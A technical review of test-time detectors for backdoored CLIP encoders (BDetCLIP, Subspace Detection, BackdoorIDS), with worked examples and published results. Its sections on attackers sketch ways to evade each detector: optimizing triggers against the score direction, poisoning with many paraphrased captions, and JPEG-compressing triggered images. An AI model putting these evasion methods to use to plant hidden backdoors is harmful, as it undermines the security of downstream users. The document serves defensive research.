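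The score is an imperfect measure of sensitivity to wording because positive and negative differences cancel. Suppose an image's differences for three classes are +0.20, −0.10 and −0.10. They total zero, so BDetCLIP flags the image even though its similarities depend heavily on the wording. Another image, with a difference of +0.03 for each class, depends much less on the wording but passes because its total is 0.09. A measure of sensitivity would have to sum the absolute differences, and the score would then no longer be a dot product.

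The three-class example also overstates the importance of the image's own class. In that example, the dog description accounts for 0.06 of the clean photo's total of 0.09. With 1,000 classes and an average difference of 0.015 for the other 999, the total would be about 15, and the dog description would account for 0.4% of it. The score would then depend almost entirely on how the photo relates to classes it does not show. The example overstates the importance of the target class in the same way, since that class is also only one of the 1,000 terms.

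This matters because the match between a triggered image and the target class can depend a great deal on wording. Niu and colleagues used their texts to classify images as well, and measured how often the attack still worked when each class was represented by its plain caption, by its descriptions, or by its caption with an unrelated sentence. A selection of their results on ImageNet, next to BDetCLIP's AUROC for the same attack:

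| Target class and trigger | Attack success: plain caption | Attack success: descriptions | Attack success: caption + unrelated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, patch | 98.3% | 82.1% | 84.0% | 0.990 |
| Ant, blended | 99.3% | 88.5% | 84.7% | 0.943 |
| Ant, patch, captions unchanged | 97.1% | 75.2% | 11.6% | 0.979 |
| Ant, blended, captions unchanged | 99.4% | 90.5% | 30.9% | 0.942 |
| Banana, patch, captions unchanged | 97.4% | 0.4% | 78.5% | 0.931 |
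| Basketball, patch, captions unchanged | 98.7% | 80.8% | 80.6% | 0.992 |

For comparison, the first of these models had an accuracy on clean images of 53.9% with plain captions, 48.3% with descriptions and 29.0% with unrelated sentences. The top two rows fit the explanation fairly well, since unrelated sentences reduced the model's accuracy on clean images by nearly half but the attack's success by only about a seventh. The next two rows don't fit, because unrelated sentences disabled most of the attacks. For the banana target, descriptions disabled nearly all of them. That figure is an outlier, but BDetCLIP's AUROC was still 0.931. BDetCLIP therefore isn't detecting a match with the target class that survives every change of wording. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* builds a detector on the opposite observation, that triggered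 images match one specific caption but not other wordings of it.

Triggered images have similar embeddings, so their dot products with the same text, and therefore their scores, must also be similar. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance from the group's mean is one minus the average cosine between pairs. With Carlini and Terzis's cosines of 0.78 and 0.1, this gives 0.22 for triggered images and 0.90 for clean ones. If the spread is about equal in all directions, the standard deviation of the triggered images' scores is roughly half that of the clean images' scores. The numbers would be different for another model, but the triggered images' scores should still fall within a fairly narrow range.

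Detection then depends mainly on where this band falls along $w$. If the band is below nearly all clean images, the AUROC is close to 1. If it is in the middle of them, the AUROC is close to 0.5, and if it is above them, the score is reversed, as STRIP's often is. The formula does not guarantee a low band. The band was low for every simple trigger that Niu and colleagues tried, so there is probably a reason, but that reason may not apply to all backdoors.

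One possible explanation is the attacker's choice of captions. In the main attacks, training pulled triggered images toward captions of the form "a photo of a banana". Unlike its descriptions, BDetCLIP's captions with unrelated sentences start the same way, so triggered images might be closer to those captions simply because of the format.

### What each kind of text contributes

An ablation in the preprint makes it possible to test this conjecture. Niu and colleagues replaced the descriptions with plain captions, and in a separate run replaced the captions with unrelated sentences by plain captions. Because the score is a sum of similarities, these two reduced versions add up exactly to the full score. Writing $T_y$ for the plain caption of class $y$:

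$$\Omega(x)=\underbrace{\sum_y\big[\phi(x,\bar S_y)-\phi(x,T_y)\big]}_{\text{description minus plain caption}}+\underbrace{\sum_y\big[\phi(x,T_y)-\phi(x,R_y)\big]}_{\text{plain caption minus caption + unrelated}}$$

Their AUROCs, with ImageNet and the ant target, were:

| Score | Patch | Blended | Patch, captions unchanged | Blended, captions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description minus plain caption | 0.979 | 0.830 | 0.953 | 0.684 |
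| Plain caption minus caption + unrelated | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.974 |
| Full score | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.979 | 0.942 |

Comparing two texts that both begin with the plain caption can detect triggered images, with AUROCs from 0.894 to 0.974. A preference for the caption format can't explain this, although it is consistent with another result, that comparing descriptions with plain captions is nearly enough to detect patch triggers. On average over the classes, adding an irrelevant sentence reduces similarity less for a triggered image than for a clean one. This is a good part of what Niu and colleagues mean by insensitivity, so their explanation holds up better for all the classes together than for the target class.

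Descriptions help most against patch triggers, and unrelated sentences help most against blended ones. For the blended trigger with unchanged captions, adding the descriptions lowers the result from 0.974 with unrelated sentences alone to 0.942 with the full score. He et al. found that patch triggers and whole-image triggers act through different parts of the encoder. This may explain why the two kinds of images end up in different places, though neither paper tests the link. A defender who doesn't know the trigger is better off using the full score, because its worst result is higher than that of either half alone.

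### How many sentences, how long, and who writes them

Using more descriptions per class improves detection slightly. Niu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.950 with one sentence per class, 0.959 with three and 0.964 with five, again for ImageNet and the ant target. Most of the gain was on the blended trigger, where AUROC rose from 0.887 to 0.928. On the patch trigger, AUROC was already 0.988 with one sentence.

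The length of the unrelated text matters much more:

| Maximum length of unrelated text | Patch | Blended | Patch, captions unchanged | Blended, captions unchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.987 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| 20 words | 0.981 | 0.777 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.908 |
| 30 words | 0.980 | 0.644 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.862 |

Lengthening the irrelevant text barely affects BDetCLIP's detection of patch triggers, but its detection of the blended trigger drops from fairly good to poor. Niu and colleagues suggest that a long irrelevant passage destroys so much of the caption's meaning that even triggered images match it much less well, as clean images do. The 10-word results are almost the same as those with one description per class, so this experiment probably also used one. The drop might be smaller with more descriptions.

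This setting is hard for an operator to check. Longer sentences change $w$, which changes the scores of both clean and triggered images, but a reference set of clean images shows only the change in clean scores. An operator who used 30-word sentences would therefore see ordinary clean scores and no sign that blended triggers were going undetected. The 10-word limit is worth keeping unless the operator has a backdoored encoder to test on.

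The choice of language model seems to matter less. With texts from the open model Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.947 for the patch trigger and 0.983 for the blended one. With Mistral 7B, also open, it was 0.983 and 0.963. Niu and colleagues don't name the dataset for this test. If it was Food101, which they used to measure the cost of writing the texts, the corresponding GPT-4 results are 0.941 and 0.977. The open models took 25 to 28 minutes to write the texts for all 101 food classes. GPT-4 took 17 minutes and cost $2.50, while GPT-4o took 7 minutes and cost 48 cents. An operator generates the texts only once per list of classes, so cost is no reason to use fewer sentences.

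A short list of classes may be a bigger problem. With 1,000 classes, the oddities of individual sentences mostly average out. A service that sorts images into five categories would have only five unrelated sentences for computing $w$, and one badly chosen sentence could shift it noticeably. The smallest list that Niu and colleagues tested had about 100 classes. In the dot product, $w$ is just a direction, so the classes used to compute it don't have to be the ones the service uses for classification. The operator could use ImageNet's 1,000 classes instead. This is untested, and the operator would need to check it on their own images, because photos unlike anything in ImageNet may score differently.

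### What an attacker who knows the prompts can do

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the idea behind BDetCLIP to evade it, and leave tests of such attacks to future work. An attacker who has the encoder, as anyone who fine-tunes and uploads one does, can write similar texts and compute $w$. They can then optimize the trigger so that the triggered image's embedding $v$ is close to the target caption and $v\cdot w$ is as high as for a clean photo. To do this, they subtract $\lambda\,(v\cdot w)$ from the loss they already minimize, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term.

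These aims probably conflict very little. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder has embeddings of 1,024 numbers, and BDetCLIP constrains only one direction in that space, $w$. Moving an embedding along $w$ changes its similarity to the captions, but $w$ is a sum over all classes, so most of what is specific to any one class should cancel. The similarities to different captions should therefore change by about the same amount, which leaves CLIP's class probabilities nearly the same. For example, a triggered image might have cosines of 0.31 for banana, 0.22 for dog and 0.20 for cat. If the move along $w$ adds 0.010, 0.012 and 0.015 respectively, banana's lead over dog shrinks from 0.090 to 0.088, and the attack works as well as before.

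An attacker who can only poison training data has less control over the embeddings, because someone else runs the training, but can still choose the captions. Pairing triggered images with sentences like GPT-4's descriptions, instead of "a photo of a banana", might move the images' embeddings closer to those of the descriptive text and raise their scores. Among the published tests, the attacks with unchanged captions come closest to this, and BDetCLIP still detected them well. But those captions came from ordinary web pages and probably had little in common with sentences about the shape of a dorsal fin. Testing this would take little work, since only the text in the 1,500 poisoned pairs needs to change.

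Keeping the prompts secret is unlikely to help much. Three different language models wrote texts that worked about equally well, which suggests that their versions of $w$ point in similar directions and that an attacker could approximate the defender's $w$ using a fourth model. Drawing new unrelated sentences every day would have the same weakness. Some attackers may not need to know about $w$ at all. Liang and colleagues published their BadCLIP attack, which optimizes its trigger against CLIP's embeddings, before BDetCLIP existed, yet it lowers BDetCLIP's AUROC to 0.694.

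## Checking whether the match holds for other wordings of the predicted caption

BDetCLIP gives the predicted class no more weight than any other class on the list. Yet a triggered image gets its label from a single learned match with the target caption. A detector can examine that match directly by measuring its strength or by checking whether it holds when the caption is reworded.

### When the match is unusually good

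Because the trigger looks much the same every time, the encoder can learn to match it to the target caption more closely than it matches an ordinary photo to its caption. The simplest text-based test therefore flags any image whose similarity to its predicted caption is abnormally high.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the effect of poisoning with two inequalities that are easy to confuse. Write $x^*$ for image $x$ with the trigger, $t$ for the image's own caption and $t^*$ for the target caption:

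$$\phi(x^*,t^*)\gg\phi(x,t^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\phi(x^*,t^*)\gg\phi(x,t)$$

Adding the trigger brings an image closer to the target caption, which is how the backdoor works. The test needs a different condition to hold, that a triggered image matches the target caption better than a clean image matches its own. An attack can succeed without meeting this condition. If a triggered image has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with "banana" and no more than 0.20 with any other class, the encoder labels it a banana, but plenty of clean photos may have a similarity above 0.25 with their own captions.

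High similarity also occurs without a backdoor. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy point out that printed words can dominate CLIP's interpretation of a picture even when the object in it is easy to recognize. A photo of a crate stenciled with "BANANA" might match "A photo of a banana." very well, and the test would flag it. Normal similarity probably also differs between classes, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging clean images from the best-matching classes would miss triggered images that match equally well. An attacker who optimizes the trigger can also aim for a typical cosine similarity instead of the highest one.

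Work on image generators gives some indirect evidence that a single similarity score is a coarse measure. *BlackMirror* (2026) deals with backdoors in text-to-image models, where the warning sign is low similarity between prompt and picture, because a backdoored generator draws something other than what the prompt describes. For one backdoor the similarity fell from 0.292 to 0.198, which a threshold could catch, but for another it fell only from 0.3206 to 0.3190, a change far too small to detect.

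A change in similarity is more informative than a single similarity score because it compares the image with itself. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measure this change by painting over a suspicious region and checking how far the image's similarity to the top few predicted captions falls. A defender can also leave the image alone and reword the caption.

### Rewording the caption once

A clean photo of a banana matches "A photo of a banana." because of what it shows, so it should also match other sentences that describe the same thing. A trigger is linked to the text the attacker paired it with, regardless of what the image shows, and that link may not extend to other wordings.

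With $t$ for the predicted caption and $t'$ for a paraphrase, such as "This picture shows a banana.", the score is

$$d(x)=\phi(x,t)-\phi(x,t')$$

and a large value is suspicious. Suppose a clean photo's cosine falls from 0.27 to 0.26 and a triggered image's from 0.31 to 0.23. The drops are 0.01 and 0.08, so a threshold of 0.04 separates them. The defender can embed the paraphrases in advance, so the test adds almost nothing to the cost of classifying the image.

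The weak point of this check is the choice of paraphrase. If the paraphrase is too close to the original caption, its embedding is nearly the same, so similarity doesn't change much for clean or triggered images. A paraphrase that is too far from the original makes clean images lose their match as well. Even a sensible paraphrase can shift the embedding in a direction that separates clean from triggered images poorly, and a defender who has no triggered images can't detect this.

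### Subspace Detection

Song, Zheng and colleagues replace the single paraphrase with a whole neighborhood of them in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*. They call the behavior of clean images "deep benign matching", meaning that the image lies close to the predicted caption and also to its variants. In "shallow malicious matching", a triggered image lies close to the exact target caption but far from its variants. Their method, Subspace Detection, has five steps:

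1. Classify the image as usual and take the predicted caption.
2. Collect variants of that caption with the same meaning.
3. Embed the caption and its variants, and fit a low-dimensional subspace to the embeddings.
4. Within the subspace, find the region that best separates clean images from triggered ones.
5. Measure how far the image's embedding is from this region, and flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

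The subspace in step 3 is a flat surface through the text embeddings. Principal component analysis, the standard way to fit one, finds the directions $u_1,\dots,u_K$ in which the embeddings vary most around their mean $\mu$. The subspace is then every point of the form $\mu+\sum_k a_k u_k$. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, while a dozen variants of one caption span at most a dozen of them, so $K$ can be small.

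Dong (2025), in *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, uses text subspaces for a different purpose, to protect models like CLIP against adversarial images. The paper's example gives three wordings for a lion, like "This is a picture of lion". Aligning subspaces was more stable than aligning single samples, which is some reason to prefer a set of paraphrases to a single one.

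A two-dimensional example with invented coordinates shows why step 4 is necessary. The exact caption, "A photo of a banana.", is at (0, 0), and three variants, A, B and C, are at (2, 1), (2, −1) and (4, 0). The subspace is the best-fitting straight line through these four points, which is the horizontal axis. A clean photo of a banana is at (2, 3), above the middle of the group. A dog photo with the trigger is at (−1, 2), near the exact caption but on the side away from the variants. The region is a small area around (5, 0), just past variant C.

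| Distance to | Clean image | Triggered image | Triggered minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption (0, 0) | 3.61 | 2.24 | −1.37 |
| Variant A (2, 1) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| Variant B (2, −1) | 4.00 | 4.24 | 0.24 |
| Variant C (4, 0) | 3.61 | 5.39 | 1.78 |
| Nearest point of the line | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Center of the region (5, 0) | 4.24 | 6.32 | 2.08 |

The difference between the two images is barely visible with variant B alone but large with variant C. Distance to the line as a whole ranks the images in the wrong order, because the line also passes through the exact caption. The region gives the widest gap, and a threshold of 5 flags only the triggered image.

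The defender has no triggered images to guide the search, so they rely on the assumption that such images gather around the exact caption. If they do, moving from that caption through the variants and slightly past them increases the distance to triggered images faster than the distance to clean ones. Moving much further is risky because points far beyond the variants no longer correspond to any sentence about bananas.

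Unlike in the drawing, images and texts do not really mix in CLIP's space. A cosine of 0.3 is a good match but corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, so an image is "near" a caption only in comparison with other images.

Song and colleagues report that Subspace Detection significantly outperforms existing detectors against state-of-the-art attacks and performs robustly on several downstream datasets. How far this result applies to another backdoor depends on how the attacker chose the captions.

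### A separate direction for every class

Suppose the distance in step 5 is the average squared distance to points $p_1,\dots,p_n$ in the region, and $v$ is the image's embedding, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v-p_i\rVert^2 = 1+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert p_i\rVert^2-2\,v\cdot\bar p$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the points. Only the last term depends on the image. For a given predicted class, the test is again a single dot product, as in BDetCLIP, except that BDetCLIP uses one direction for all images and this test uses a different one for each predicted class.

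An operator with a fixed list of classes can therefore compute every $\bar p$ in advance. With 1,000 classes and 20 variants each, this means computing 20,000 text embeddings once. The other terms differ from class to class, and so does the usual value of $v\cdot\bar p$ for clean images. A single threshold for all classes will concentrate false alarms in a few of them, while setting separate thresholds requires clean images of every class.

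The test also depends on the predicted label, which is often wrong for clean images. The backdoored ResNet-50 models in Niu and colleagues' experiments classified only about 54% of clean ImageNet photos correctly. If the encoder mistakes a wolf for a husky, the photo may match the exact husky caption slightly better than the wolf caption but match other sentences about huskies poorly. Triggered images should show the same pattern, so misclassified photos will probably make up a good part of the false alarms.

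### How often new wording breaks an attack

The attack success rates that Niu and colleagues measured with plain captions and with GPT-4's descriptions also bear on shallow matching. These descriptions change the wording more than a paraphrase does, so a shallow match should suffer badly. The results for eleven attacks on ImageNet, with plain captions first and descriptions second, were:

| Target class | Patch | Blended | Patch, captions unchanged | Blended, captions unchanged |
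|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 98.3% → 82.1% | 99.3% → 88.5% | 97.1% → 75.2% | 99.4% → 90.5% |
| Banana | | 99.8% → 93.2% | 97.4% → 0.4% | 99.4% → 86.2% |
| Basketball | 99.0% → 96.2% | 98.0% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 80.8% | 99.7% → 91.7% |

One of the eleven attacks stopped working entirely. The other ten mostly still worked, though their average success rate fell from 98.9% to 87.0%, a relative loss of 12%. The descriptions reduced accuracy on clean images by about as much, 10% to 13% in relative terms.

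Rewording all the captions and flagging any image whose label changes is therefore not a reliable way to detect triggered images. Based on the table, this method would catch about 97% of triggered images for the banana patch with unchanged captions. For the basketball patch, it would flag only 2.8% to 3.8% of triggered images but at least 6.1% of clean ones, because rewording lowers the model's accuracy on clean images by 6.1 percentage points.

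These figures are compatible with shallow matching, because a triggered image can keep its label even as its similarity to the caption falls. Suppose a triggered image has a cosine of 0.31 with the banana caption and 0.22 with the runner-up, and that rewording the captions as descriptions lowers these to 0.24 and 0.21. The image is still labeled banana, so the attack counts as a success, although its similarity to the banana text has dropped by 0.07. For a clean photo, the drop might be only 0.01. Subspace Detection measures similarity to the text, so it could catch an attack even if the label survives every rewording.

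Success rates near 100% also hide differences. If banana's lead over the next class follows a normal distribution whose spread stays the same, the fall from 97.4% to 0.4% corresponds to a shift of 4.6 standard deviations. Under the same assumption, the basketball patch's fall from 99.0% to 96.2% corresponds to a shift of about 0.55 standard deviations. On this rough scale, wording affected the banana backdoor about eight times as much as the basketball one.

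Poor descriptions of bananas can't fully explain the collapse, because two blended attacks on the same class still worked 93.2% and 86.2% of the time. The trigger, the captions and the details of training must all contribute. A defender can't observe any of these in a suspect encoder, so they can't know beforehand whether its backdoor, if it has one, is sensitive to wording like the banana patch or insensitive like the basketball patch.

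Five of the eleven attacks also suited the assumption, because the poisoned images were captioned with the class template and Niu and colleagues used the same template for classification. The predicted caption was therefore the text that the trigger had been learned with. A service with its own template would be using a paraphrase of the attacker's caption. Triggered images would not gather around the service's "exact" caption, and the attacker's caption might be among the variants instead. The gap that Subspace Detection relies on would then shrink or even reverse.

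### If the attacker trains on many captions

An attacker can try to make the match deep. Suppose the poisoned pairs use $K$ different captions of the target class, with embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_K$ of length 1. Training raises the average similarity between the triggered image and these captions, which is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}v\cdot t_k=v\cdot\bar t$$

where $\bar t$ is their mean. This is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as $\bar t$. With one caption, the triggered image is drawn to that caption. With many, it is drawn to the middle of the group, where the paraphrases are.

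In the drawing, an attacker who trained on the caption and all three variants would aim at their mean, (2, 0), instead of (0, 0). If the triggered image keeps the same offset from its target, it moves from (−1, 2) to (1, 2). Its distance to the center of the region falls from 6.32 to 4.47, close to the clean image's 4.24. This is below the threshold of 5, so the check no longer detects it.

An attacker can evade this check with little extra effort. Carlini and Terzis's original recipe already uses a set of captions, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's threat model requires a trigger that works across prompt templates, which makes sense for an attacker who doesn't know how users will phrase their captions. Unlike evading BDetCLIP, evading this check doesn't require a separate training objective, because if the target is "banana", moving an image closer to other sentences about bananas already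 serves the attack.

However, the derivation covers only the half of CLIP's loss that pulls matching pairs together, and the evidence is mixed. The attacks with unchanged captions were trained on web captions, which vary in wording. If that variety made the match depend less on exact wording, these attacks should have withstood the descriptions better than those trained on a single template. Across the table's five such comparisons, the attack with varied captions did better in two, by 2 and 6 percentage points, and worse in three, by 7 to 15 points, and the only attack that collapsed also had varied captions.

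The comparison is confounded because the poisoned images in these attacks showed the target class. The encoder could partly rely on the bananas in the picture, which made learning the trigger less necessary. An attacker who trained on sentences like GPT-4's, instead of web captions, might also do better.

A fairer test would poison two encoders with the same trigger on the same unrelated images, using a single caption for one and several hundred for the other, and run Subspace Detection on both. The larger set of captions should include descriptive sentences as well as simple variations on "a photo of". Anyone considering the method can run this test with a clean CLIP model and 1,500 poisoned pairs.

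## Masking the image step by step and watching its embedding

Subspace Detection can fail if the attacker worded the poisoned captions differently than the defender expects. BackdoorIDS (Huang et al.) avoids this problem because it uses no text. It masks more and more of the incoming image and tracks how its embedding changes. It needs only the image encoder and the image under test, so it also works on encoders trained without captions.

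### Why the embedding should jump

While the trigger is active, it determines most of the embedding, so masking other parts of the image has little effect. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the remaining content. A clean image has no trigger, so its embedding should change gradually as more of the image is masked.

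Carlini and Terzis's cosine of 0.78 between two triggered images gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a triggered image's embedding has a fixed trigger part, with 78% of its squared length, and a content part at right angles to it, with the other 22%. If masking changes the direction of the content part from $c$ to $c'$, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the old and new embeddings is

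$$1-(0.78+0.22\,c\cdot c')=0.22\,(1-c\cdot c')$$

The same mask would move a clean image's embedding by $1-c\cdot c'$, about 4.5 times as far. When the trigger fails, only the content part remains, and the embedding moves by at least $1-\sqrt{0.22}\approx 0.53$. This move may be spread over several masking steps but should still be noticeable.

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) had already used masking to find poisoned training images, on the assumption that covering the trigger changes which cluster an image falls into. It reached 96% accuracy on a poisoned 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the best earlier method reached 3%. BackdoorIDS applies a similar idea to one image at a time, without the training data.

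### The algorithm

1. Divide the image into a grid of 16×16 cells and mask the 256 cells one after another in random order, keeping a copy of the image at each stage.
2. Discard the last quarter of this sequence, because even clean images' embeddings shift a lot when almost nothing is visible. Encode the remaining copies, of which there are about 192.
3. Compute the average cosine distance $\tilde P$ among the first five embeddings.
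4. Multiply $\tilde P$ by a scale factor $s$ to get a radius.
5. Group all the embeddings with a clustering algorithm that uses this radius, and flag the image if they form more than one cluster.

With $d_{ij}$ for the cosine distance between embeddings $i$ and $j$, the average in step 3 is

$$\tilde P=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{0\le i<j\le 4} d_{ij}$$

The first five copies include the original image, so each has at most four masked cells, or 1.6% of the area. The trigger very likely still works in these copies, so $\tilde P$ is small for a triggered image. The method thus computes the standard for a large movement from each image itself, without a reference set.

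The clustering algorithm is DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance. It counts the points within the radius of each point. In BackdoorIDS, a point is a core point if this count, including the point itself, is at least five. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, as does any other point within the radius of one of them. All remaining points are outliers.

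According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.DBSCAN*, the radius does not limit how far apart two points in a cluster can be. The embeddings of a clean image can therefore end up far from where they started and still form a single cluster, as long as each step is short.

### A worked example

Here are two invented sequences, shortened to 12 embeddings each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the embeddings lie on a straight line, so distances add up.

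| Masked copy | Clean: distance from previous | Triggered: distance from previous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 0.015 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 11 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| **Average distance among the first five** | **0.021** | **0.0046** |
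| **Radius with a scale factor of 5** | **0.105** | **0.023** |

The clean image's longest step is 0.018, well below its radius, so all its embeddings form one cluster. The triggered image's embedding jumps by 0.300 at the seventh copy, more than ten times its radius, and BackdoorIDS flags it.

At a radius of 0.023, the five embeddings after the jump are too far apart to form a second cluster, so DBSCAN treats them as outliers. Scikit-learn labels all outliers −1, and Huang and colleagues' formula counts distinct labels, so this image has two. A programmer who mistakenly removed the outliers before counting would find one cluster and pass the image as clean. With a scale factor of 50, the radius is 0.23 and the last five embeddings do form a second cluster. With a factor of 70, the radius is 0.322, which is large enough to join the embeddings before and after the jump into one cluster, so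 the image passes as clean.

At a scale factor of 5 or 50, the first five embeddings always share a cluster. At least one of them has an average distance of no more than $\tilde P$ to the other four, so each of the four is within $4\tilde P$ of it, which is inside the radius. An image therefore passes only if every later embedding connects to this first cluster. One stray embedding among nearly 200 gets the image flagged, which probably explains some of the false alarms. With a factor below 4, all the embeddings could in principle be outliers, in which case they would share one label and the image would pass.

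### Results on image-only encoders

Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS on BadEncoder and Drupe, two attacks against image encoders that have no text encoder. Each encoder was a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with a classifier on top trained on clean images. The trigger was a white square covering about 10% of a 32×32 image. Drupe also trains the encoder so that the embeddings of triggered images have nearly the same distribution as those of clean images.

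| Attack | Task | Triggered images | Clean images | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | House numbers | 1,302 | 24,730 | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| Drupe | Traffic signs | 632 | 11,998 | 82.75% | 19.18% |

The paper also reports 2,138 false alarms among 11,998 clean images for Drupe, which works out to 17.8%, slightly below the rate in the table.

BackdoorIDS missed 109 of Drupe's triggered images, but the attack succeeded on only 49% of these, compared with 89.5% of those that BackdoorIDS caught. After detection, 48 of the 632 triggered images (7.59%) still reached the target class. BackdoorIDS caught about 91% of the triggered images that fooled the classifier.

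This supports the proposed mechanism. If the trigger does not dominate the embedding, masking has no backdoor effect to remove, so the embedding should drift like that of a clean image.

Neither test involves CLIP, and both use a large, plain trigger, which makes them fairly easy in that respect. On CLIP, BackdoorIDS caught most images carrying the optimized patch from Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, but it also flagged more than a quarter of clean ImageNet photos.

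### The scale factor and other settings

Huang and colleagues set the scale factor to 5 for the small encoders and 50 for CLIP. They found that encoders trained on very large datasets place lightly masked copies of a clean image closer together, so $\tilde P$ is smaller. If it were 0.002 instead of 0.021, a factor of 5 would give a radius of only 0.01, and an ordinary step of 0.015 later in the sequence could break the cluster. A factor of 50 would give a radius of 0.1, about the same as the clean image's in the example.

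Raising the factor makes the embeddings less likely to split, so BackdoorIDS flags fewer images, both clean and triggered. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the false positive rate fell steeply at first while the true positive rate fell only slightly. They therefore suggest a large factor when the attack is unknown. An operator with some clean images can measure the drop in false positives, but not how many triggered images the higher factor lets through.

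Two other settings change the radius. Using more than five embeddings to compute $\tilde P$ lowered detection slightly but reduced false alarms sharply, to nearly zero when many were used. This makes sense because more of the image is masked by the last of these copies, so the average distance is larger. A coarser grid has a similar effect, since the first four cells of an 8×8 grid cover 6.25% of the image instead of 1.6%. On BadEncoder, switching to the 8×8 grid lowered the true positive rate from 95.8% to 91.3% and the false positive rate from 17.4% to 12.7%. On CLIP, the true positive rate fell from 95.8% to 86.4% and the false positive rate from 25.8% to 6.7%.

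The coarser grid also reduces computation, with about 48 copies to encode instead of 192. At the default setting, the test took 0.03 seconds per image on the encoder attacked by BadEncoder and 0.2 seconds on a CLIP vision transformer, using one RTX 4090 graphics card. For a service that processes many images, the test requires far more computation than BDetCLIP.

The stopping point matters less. Results barely changed when Huang and colleagues stopped masking anywhere between 50% and 90% of the cells, though on CLIP a few more triggered images got through at 50%. They say a trigger fails once almost half of it is covered, but this result suggests that less is enough for some triggers. The CLIP trigger was a 32×32 square in the center of a 224×224 image, and 77% of it lies in just four cells. Masking half of all cells at random covers at least two of those four in 69% of images, and at least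 one in 94%. If the trigger failed only after two cells were covered, stopping at 50% should have hurt detection badly. The small drop fits better with one covered cell usually being enough.

The random order of masking had little effect on the overall rates. Over ten orders, the true positive rate for BadEncoder ranged from 94.7% to 96.2% and the false positive rate from 17.3% to 17.8%. These rates don't show whether the same clean images caused the false alarms each time. Checking this requires only a set of clean images. If the false alarms came from different images in different orders, an operator could run the test with several orders and flag only images that fail most of them.

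### Noise and JPEG compression

BackdoorIDS remained effective when Huang and colleagues added random noise to the images. On BadEncoder, false alarms rose slowly as the noise also made the encoder less accurate, and on CLIP the noise had a negligible effect.

JPEG compression impaired detection more. On BadEncoder, detection was stable until the quality setting reached 20, where it declined slightly. The attack success rate did not rise, so compression had probably disabled the trigger in the missed images. On CLIP with a vision transformer, detection failed completely below a quality of 40. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail, which high-resolution images have more of.

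That explanation leaves open whether the trigger survives compression. If it does, an attacker can evade BackdoorIDS by saving the picture at low quality before uploading it; otherwise, there is no attack left to detect. An operator who accepts heavily compressed images should measure the attack success rate at the same quality settings before relying on this detector.

### When a clean image jumps too

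In a photo of a kite in a cloudless sky, the kite might fill four of the 256 cells. The first four masked cells then have a 94% chance of containing only sky. Masking sky hardly changes the embedding, so $\tilde P$ and the radius are both small. When the mask reaches the kite, only sky remains in the picture and the embedding jumps. The sequence has the same shape as that of an image with a patch trigger, and BackdoorIDS uses no other information to tell them apart.

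A busy street scene is less likely to cause a false alarm. Almost every cell contains something, so the first few masks already move the embedding and the radius is large. Clean images whose meaning depends on one small region should therefore cause a disproportionate share of false alarms. Printed words are another likely cause.

Huang and colleagues do not break down their false alarms by content. In their Drupe results, the classifier got 74% of the wrongly flagged images right, compared with 78% of the clean images that passed, so the false alarms were not just images the encoder handled poorly. An operator could test the kite explanation directly by running BackdoorIDS on photos with marked object outlines and comparing the false positive rates for small and large objects. A clean CLIP model would be enough for this test.

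Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy mask one cell at a time, uncover it before moving to the next, and record how far the embedding moves each time. This produces a map of the regions that affect the embedding most, which could help someone review flagged images. The map would highlight the kite in a false alarm and the patch in an image with a patch trigger. A blended trigger has no such region, because masking one cell of an 8×8 grid hides only a sixty-fourth of it. Cumulative masking, as in BackdoorIDS, can eventually disable a blended trigger.

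### How well the attention explanation holds up

Huang and colleagues explain the jump by a shift in attention. A working trigger, whether a patch or a blended pattern, draws almost all attention to itself, which they call "attention hijacking". Once the trigger fails, attention returns to the ordinary content of the image, which they call "attention restoration".

This can't be the literal mechanism in the two image-only tests, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the encoders attacked by BadEncoder and Drupe, have no attention heads. For them, "attention" can only mean which pixels influence the output. BackdoorIDS still worked on both encoders.

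The study by He and colleagues provides a better test for CLIP's vision transformers. They found that patch triggers act mainly through attention heads in the last layer, which fits the hijacking account. But some heads in that layer were unaffected, and some still represented their usual properties, such as color or location. Some information about the rest of the picture therefore survives, as expected if two triggered images have a cosine similarity of 0.78 instead of 1.

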